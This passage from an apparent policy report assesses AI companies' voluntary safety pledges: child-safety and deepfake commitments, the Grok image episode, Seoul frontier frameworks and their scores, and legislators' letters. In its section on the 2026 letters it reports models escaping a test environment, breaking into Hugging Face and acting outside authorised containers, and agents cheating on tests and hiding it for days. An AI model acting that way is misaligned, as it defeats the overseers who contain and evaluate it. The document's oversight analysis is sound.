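- Anthropic detected 859 instances of abuse material in what users submitted, and reported all of them.
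- Civitai detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on sexualising children, and 191 abuse images among its outputs.

There were also gaps in the companies' safeguards. A year after signing, Anthropic was still "in the process of adopting" measures to keep abuse material out of its training data. Metaphysic did not yet red-team its models consistently, Invoke did not scan uploads for known abuse images, and Mistral AI did not scan what its hosted models produced. Part of the problem is legal. Meta pointed out that American law forbids creating abuse images even to test a safety system, which limits how thoroughly a company can check its models.

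Thorn did not audit any of this, and it listed gaps, the most useful part of the exercise, only for companies that agreed to the analysis. For the promises about training and testing, those companies were Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. The entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies with the most users, do not list gaps.

### The White House pledge on sexual images

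In May 2024 the White House (2024) called on payment processors, app stores, cloud providers and search engines to help stop image-based sexual abuse (making or sharing intimate images without consent). On 12 September the White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to source their data responsibly and keep abusive images out of it. All except Common Crawl, which collects web pages that developers use for training, also agreed to stress-test their models and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

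The announcement included no reporting requirement. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* noted that it also set no consequences for breaking the commitments, and that Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had not joined. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, which all offered image generators, had not joined either. Anthropic signed although it had no model that could produce images, so the promise on nude images required little of it.

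Some companies announced more concrete steps. GitHub banned the sharing of software designed to make such images, and the payment services Cash App and Square said they would curb payments to companies that produce or publish them. The 19th (2024) described cutting off payments as an effective way to spur action. This tactic can also affect nudifier companies that would never sign a pledge.

The same day, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Discord, Hugging Face and others endorsed a separate set of principles from civil society groups, described in NNEDV's *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024). Tech.co's *X Absent as Big Tech & Biden Look to End Sexually Violent* notes that X had not joined.

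### Does a narrower promise work better?

The Munich accord dealt with only one harm in one year, but its wording was still imprecise, so a company could satisfy "seeking to detect" with almost any effort. The child-safety principles were easier to check because they were more specific. Working with two child-safety organisations was enough to earn Meta credit in the 2023 scoring, but Thorn's principles require a company to explain separately what it does about training data, uploads and outputs. These separate explanations let readers learn that Invoke was not scanning uploads.

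Critics can reply, with a good deal of evidence, that a narrow pledge is easy to keep and changes little. Civitai and Invoke had no shortfall on cleaning training data because they train no models. Meta described its reports of abuse images to the American clearinghouse as a legal obligation, so that part of the pledge repeated existing law. Progress was slower on harder problems. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) found that more companies needed a plan for models that combine pictures of children with adult content, and that search engines and model-hosting sites did not consistently remove nudifiers.

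The principles required something new, or Thorn would have had no gaps to list, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. It is harder to tell whether the principles caused the progress, since companies might have built the same filters without signing. A more serious weakness is that the companies most likely to cause the harm do not have to sign.

### Grok and the limits of a pledge

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon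 Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The non-profit also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That figure is rougher because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

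xAI had signed none of the three pledges. X had signed only the Munich accord, which did not cover sexual images and had already expired.

X first warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content with Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that governments then demanded internal data and threatened to suspend X and Grok. X restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January. Within days Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January X blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying users.

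No pledge brought about this change. It is harder to tell how much the law and bad publicity each contributed. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) linked the decision to widespread criticism. But X gave up the feature entirely only after Ofcom had opened its investigation, which suggests that the threat of penalties mattered.

xAI's announcement in January was itself a narrow voluntary promise, and it had an obvious gap. It covered the Grok account on X, while the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on Grok's platform. The following month the British MP Jess Asato, whom Grok users had targeted, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent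 safeguards into the chatbot, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

The law has also been slow. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on nudifiers took effect in the first week of December. The European Commission was already investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce the ones it had.

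## 2024 to 2025: The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks they produced

Sixteen organisations accepted the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. These deal mainly with severe harms that future models might cause, unlike the 2024 pledges on elections, child abuse and sexual deepfakes, which dealt with harms already visible. Each signatory promised to publish a plan for recognising when a model had become too dangerous, and to stop work on that model if nothing could make it safe enough.

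The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings that Britain had started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. But in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

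### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nine of them had signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI and six organisations based outside the United States: Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

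The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the promises under three "outcomes":

1. Companies identify, assess and manage risks. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and set out what they will do if a model reaches one.
2. Companies are accountable for doing this. They assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to it, and keep their internal governance under review.
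3. Companies are open about it. They publish how they are carrying out the promises, share sensitive details with governments where appropriate, and explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking them.

The first outcome contains the strongest promise. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House commitments contained no such promise. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop.

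In other ways the text is more exact than its 2023 predecessor. Companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

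The companies also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments, including red-teaming and public reports on what a model can do. British legislators later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. The text applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this exempts any company slightly behind the leaders, though not from the duty to publish a framework.

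### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. The British government added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

Some signatories had published a safety framework before they promised to do so in Seoul. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, followed in July 2024. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), these were the only four frameworks in existence as of September 2024.

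By March 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from twelve companies. The eight new ones were from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Any of these companies that missed the Seoul deadline missed it by weeks at most, except xAI, which had published only a draft and did not finish it until August. Eight new frameworks in about six months is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything from the 2023 commitments, which had no deadline.

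The companies' safety frameworks received little attention at the Paris summit. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards innovation and investment. Companies presented their frameworks off-site, at hastily organised sessions in hotels around Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Two signatories, IBM and Samsung, published documents that METR does not count among the published frameworks. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for "on-device" AI, which runs on a phone or other gadget.

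Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The same six names were still on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. The latest checks on each of them have the same result:

- Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had no public framework in June 2026, when the campaign group behind Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finished collecting evidence. The index ranked Mistral last of nine developers.
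- 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute had none in early 2026. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper they revised that year, still listed all four as missing.

Cohere and Naver published frameworks even though they were well behind the leaders. This weakens a defense some of the six might offer, that they no longer train anything close to a frontier model. If we count xAI's draft, 12 of the 20 signatories did what they had promised to do by February 2025.

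### China's own commitments

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they did join the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024. Zhipu signed both. The pledge's text comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

The Future of Life Institute quotes several provisions of the Chinese commitments. Signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". They also agree to test how reliably language models perform in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law. The baselines resemble Seoul's thresholds, but the Chinese text gives more space to ordinary reliability. METR points readers to a Carnegie article on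 how the two sets of commitments mirror each other.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have not published their own safety frameworks, though only Zhipu broke a Seoul commitment by not doing so. In its index, the institute accuses all three of "complete passivity" because they leave the most extreme risks to government guidance. That is a little harsh on companies that work under binding national rules, and the institute gave its graders a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge the companies purely by American publishing habits. Still, an outsider cannot tell from DeepSeek's signature on a shared text which dangers it tests for or what result would make it hold a model back.

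### What a framework contains

A typical framework is a set of if-then rules that specify which safeguards a model must have once it reaches each capability threshold. Microsoft's framework, for example, sorts models into four levels by how much they could help someone with weapons of mass destruction. A "low" model offers only what is already public. A "medium" model gives some help to an expert working on a known threat. A "high" model gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one. A "critical" model significantly lowers the barriers even for a low-skilled person.

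METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
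| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. A minority also cover models that copy themselves, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Cohere's framework instead deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real problems, but most are not the severe risks that the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

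The two rows on halting matter most because they cover the promise not to develop or deploy a model that cannot be made safe enough. Only six companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had neither. METR counted whether each element was present, but a framework can mention a halt without binding the company to one.

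### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how much each framework commits its company to. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions:

- *Risk identification* covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how they could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model or its safeguards had crossed the line.
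- *Risk treatment* covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and continued monitoring.
- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and more important criteria carry more weight. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One criterion is whether a company states, at least qualitatively, the most risk it will accept. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from automated scams. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe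 harm" without defining it.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
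| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score for the twelve companies was 18%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. No company put a probability on the harm it would tolerate. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies hope to do. Seven companies had nothing on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

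Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the best score, 50%, on halting development when safeguards fall short. That score was generous to xAI, whose framework said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the same danger with weaker ones. If several companies write such clauses, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have since weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

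There were strong provisions too, often in unexpected places. G42 committed to a yearly external audit. Naver promised to retest its models every three months, or whenever their performance had increased sixfold. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. (The paper's abstract says 51%, but the figures in its results average 54%.)

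G42 came third, but SaferAI, which developed the criteria and did the scoring, also "co-wrote" G42's framework, according to SaferAI's founder (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). The paper that reports the scores discloses SaferAI's role in a footnote and gives the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. G42 still had the advantage of a co-author who knew what the scorers would look for.

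A good framework also doesn't guarantee that the company will follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores quickly become outdated. Anthropic's 34% was for its May 2025 policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4.

### A second opinion

The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed Anthropic's deleted web page, graded the 16 first signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and published the results nine days after the deadline. Anthropic again came first, with a B-, and six organisations got an F (The Midas Project, 2025). The same number of first signatories are missing from METR's count of published frameworks, if we include IBM and Samsung.

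According to the tracker, ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Months later, Stelling and colleagues used a far more detailed method and reached much the same view of the thresholds. The two assessments agree on which companies were ahead and how low the standard was, although a campaigning group's letter grades are a crude measure.

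### Is aviation a fair yardstick?

The top score was only 34%, but the companies never agreed to meet the standard used. The criteria are adapted from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), in which Campos and colleagues draw on risk management in safety-critical industries. They argue that these industries have refined the practice over decades, while AI developers have applied few of its principles.

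Stelling and colleagues add that regulators, investors and the public may expect an AI safety framework to provide the same kind of assurance they get from a nuclear operator or a bank. They also think AI needs more advance planning than older industries did. Those industries improved safety largely by learning from accidents, but an engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond human control might leave nobody able to apply the lessons.

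But the lack of accidents also makes the borrowed methods harder to use. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail from the records of thousands of valves, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Unlike valves, some AI models also behave differently when they are being inspected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds unsolved problems specific to frontier AI at every stage of the conventional risk management process. A developer that announced a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a pandemic would be making the number up, which could mislead people more than the word "severe" does. Stelling and colleagues concede part of this, calling their benchmark "aspirational" and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

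The objection is convincing for some criteria and weak for others. A company doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to set up an internal audit or appoint a risk officer who can object to a launch. Banks have done both for years, so the seven scores of zero on internal audit are much harder to excuse than the missing probabilities. The results fit this distinction, because a framework combining the best provisions from all twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies have not adopted them, while methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented.

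Comparing companies with their peers doesn't depend on aviation as a standard, and the median score is still only a third of what a company would get by matching the best score on every criterion. This comparison is also imperfect, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier, and a company with no dangerous models risks little by promising to handle them strictly.

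The Seoul text is a better standard than either because the companies accepted it. They agreed to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, yet Stelling and colleagues found that no framework documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for measurable thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is easier to measure: a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

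## 2024 to 2026: Legislators question AI developers about their promises

Since 2024, American and British legislators have questioned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about particular safety promises, mostly by letter, which is the weakest tool legislators have. Companies can ignore the grades researchers give their safety frameworks, but legislators are harder to ignore because they can change the law and can sometimes order people to give evidence.

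### What obliges a company to answer

Any member of Congress or Parliament can write to a company. The letter usually sets a deadline, but no matter how many members sign it, the company breaks no law if it replies late, never replies, or just sends a link to its blog.

At a hearing, legislators can question AI developers in public, and a witness who lies to Congress risks prosecution. But executives can decline an invitation to testify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

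A congressional inquiry does not by itself oblige companies to answer. Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) concerns chatbots that may harm children. Such a demand is only a request until a committee issues a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Congress can hold anyone who defies a subpoena in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. A subpoena normally requires the approval of the committee's chair or a majority vote, so members of the minority party can rarely issue one.

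British committees formally have a similar power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the power to require written evidence and documents and to examine witnesses. But the House of Commons last fined someone for contempt in the seventeenth century, and its orders do not apply to people abroad.

### OpenAI and a fifth of its computing power

When OpenAI launched its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the team had never received that share.

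Senator Schatz (2024) and four colleagues cited that report in a letter to Altman on 22 July 2024. In the first of twelve questions, they asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it would not, what percentage safety research was getting. In the last, they requested documents on how OpenAI planned to meet its 2023 White House commitments, which did not themselves require such an account. The senators also asked OpenAI not to enforce agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, and to let the government test its next foundation model before release.

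OpenAI answered on 31 July, almost two weeks early. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it would uphold its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman repeated the pledge on social media the next day, as NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) also reports.

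This was a direct answer, but it changed the promise. The original pledge was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI held in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total, so a fifth of all its resources would be a much larger commitment. But "safety-related research" is a much broader category than the superalignment team's work, and could include making a chatbot refuse rude requests. "Multiple years" has no end date. As reported, the answer also gave no figure for the year that had already passed, so the senators could not tell whether OpenAI was on track.

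OpenAI's other answers were firmer, though the letter may not have prompted the commitments in them. OpenAI said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Journalists had exposed those terms in May, and OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from them. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote separately to OpenAI, concerned that such agreements might stop employees from warning regulators. In August OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its models. Anthropic, which the five senators had not written to, signed a similar agreement at the same time.

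### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a short model card that April.

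In August, about 60 British legislators signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind, the company he heads, of a "breach of trust". PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and its volunteers had emailed legislators asking them to sign. The letter now has 63 signatories. Only 14 are members of the House of Commons, and the others are peers, bishops, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They signed as individuals, although Google DeepMind is based in London and a Commons committee could have summoned Hassabis.

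The signatories cited Google's Seoul promises to test models before deploying them and to be open about the process, including any role outsiders played. They complained that Google had launched the model without a safety report, that the model card lacked substantive detail on outside testing, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

In its defence, Google pointed out that it had launched the model as "experimental", by which it meant a limited release to gather feedback and improve the model before general availability. It said that it had run safety tests and red-teaming before the March launch, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. General availability came in June, with a longer technical report. When the legislators' letter appeared, Google replied that it was fulfilling its public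 commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The legislators had anticipated the first argument. When anyone on the internet can use a model, they wrote, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They are right, because a safety report is useful when people can read it as they become exposed to the risk, and labelling a model "experimental" does not reduce their exposure. Google had also opened the model to users of its free app within days, so it is hard to call the release limited.

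But neither the Seoul text nor the White House pledge sets a deadline for publication. The Seoul text requires testing before deployment, and the White House pledge calls for reports on significant public releases. A literal reader could therefore conclude that Google kept both promises, even though it was slow and reluctant to publish.

Under the Seoul text, companies share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Google's home government is the United States, so British legislators had no special claim to those details. But Google had promised the public an explanation of the role of outside testers. Its refusal to answer journalists' questions about the UK institute is therefore a better case for a breach than the missing model card.

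The signatories asked Google to define deployment as public access, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and TIME both covered the letter. Google's reply accepted none of the three demands. In November 2025, however, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of launch, although it called the release a "preview". It also named several outside testers, including the UK institute and Apollo Research.

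In 2025, OpenAI and xAI also released products before publishing safety reports on them. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, arguing that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and a model card in August. The companies gave different explanations, but each had kept the power to decide which models needed a report and when it was due.

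### Anthropic and two letters from one congressman

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its chatbot Claude against roughly 30 targets. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Anthropic sent the head of its red team to the hearing in December. The committee asked about this attack, not about a broken promise.

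On 2 April 2026, after part of the source code for Anthropic's coding tool leaked, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sent the company a letter. He asked about the leak and why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety policies. In a statement issued two days before the letter and included in Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), Anthropic blamed the leak on human error and did not mention the policies.

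A second request from Gottheimer was more successful. Organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding software vulnerabilities, had signed non-disclosure agreements that barred them from sharing their findings. Gottheimer asked Anthropic to change this, and the company announced exceptions that let participants share findings responsibly, according to Representative Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company doing what a letter asked, though the account comes from Gottheimer, who claims credit for the change. The participants presumably wanted the change too, and it required little of Anthropic.

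### The letters of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three hacking incidents of its own. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

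Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues followed on 10 August with 23 questions and asked OpenAI to publish its logs. Two of the questions were about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In one, they asked how OpenAI had classified the models under it and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began.

The other concerned a model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High for cybersecurity. According to the legislators, the framework required safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI did not put them in place, arguing that the model could not work alone for long periods. But that month OpenAI also acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for this ability, though it had promised nearly a year earlier to develop them. If this account is right, OpenAI justified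 omitting the safeguards by citing a limitation that it could not properly measure. No other question in these letters tied a specific promise so closely to specific conduct.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and mostly pointed to material it had already published or helped others produce. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine unresolved subjects, including how the models were classified under the framework, how many times models had reached the internet without permission, and whether OpenAI had told law enforcement.

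Anthropic received a parallel letter from Representative Casar on the same day as OpenAI and replied by the 24 August deadline. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. Anthropic did report that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months, and that it began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar published both companies' replies with *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), so outsiders can judge them.

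Some of the criticism was unfair. Casar faulted both companies for not committing to guardrails that would "guarantee" no recurrence, which no honest developer could promise. Publishing complete logs might also reveal security flaws that others could exploit. But OpenAI could have answered the question about its framework with a level, a date and a name, without guaranteeing anything or publishing complete logs.

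Senators then raised the limits on the outside investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote on 9 September that OpenAI had given them data from only one week. Casar had described six days of supervised access to material covering 26 June to 13 July, so one of them had the scope wrong. Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI had told its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

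*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley opened an investigation in the same week and asked for internal communications by 1 October. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) includes one statement responding to both senators, in which OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

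Altman did not attend Hawley's hearing, and no witness could answer for OpenAI's decisions. Much of the evidence came from outside evaluators. METR's president, Chris Painter, described how the agents had cheated on their tests and spent days hiding it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called for independent evaluation throughout a model's development. Liu reported that the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive practices might apply, but that new ones were needed.

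### How much the letters achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to at least three of these letters: the senators' in 2024 and Casar's two in 2026. Each reply had some substance, but none fully answered the question most directly about the company's own conduct. Google responded through statements to the press, as did OpenAI in September 2026. These judgements rely partly on the legislators, who have little to gain from saying they are satisfied. Companies may also say more in private briefings than in writing.

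Changes in the companies' conduct are harder to attribute to the letters. OpenAI presented its account of the Hugging Face incident at a security conference on 6 August, four days before Casar wrote, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI admitted causing it. OpenAI later held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, but it had strong reasons to do so without a letter, including the risk of another break-in. Google was quicker to publish its report on Gemini 3, which came out less than three months after the British letter. By then, however, California had passed its law on safety frameworks and Google had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Either could explain the quicker report.

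The Glasswing letter probably made more difference because it asked for one specific thing that was easy to do. Letters that fail can still be useful, since a written reply records a company's position on a certain date. OpenAI's 2024 answer was vague, but it makes it harder for the company to say later that the 20% pledge ended with the superalignment team.

### British committees turn to the government

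On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Two of its members, Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed the letter to Google a year earlier. The committee made 20 recommendations to ministers, including that developers and the firms that use their systems should have duties to look for and address risks. Ministers had two months to respond, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules.

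The human rights committee was concerned mainly with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with frontier models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. Several concern measures that legislators had already asked companies to adopt voluntarily. The signatories had asked Google for independent verification of safety claims and for safety evidence before release, and the five senators had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. The committee also pointed out that there is no statutory power to obtain access to models, so the UK AI Security Institute still needs developers' consent to test them.

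## 2025 to 2026: How the companies' own safety policies changed, and whether they held

Legislators can cite a company's safety framework against it, but the company can change the text. The leading American developers have all revised their frameworks since the start of 2025, and they most weakened the promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model that might have reached the framework's highest danger level, a finding no developer had announced before.

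### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and set out the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

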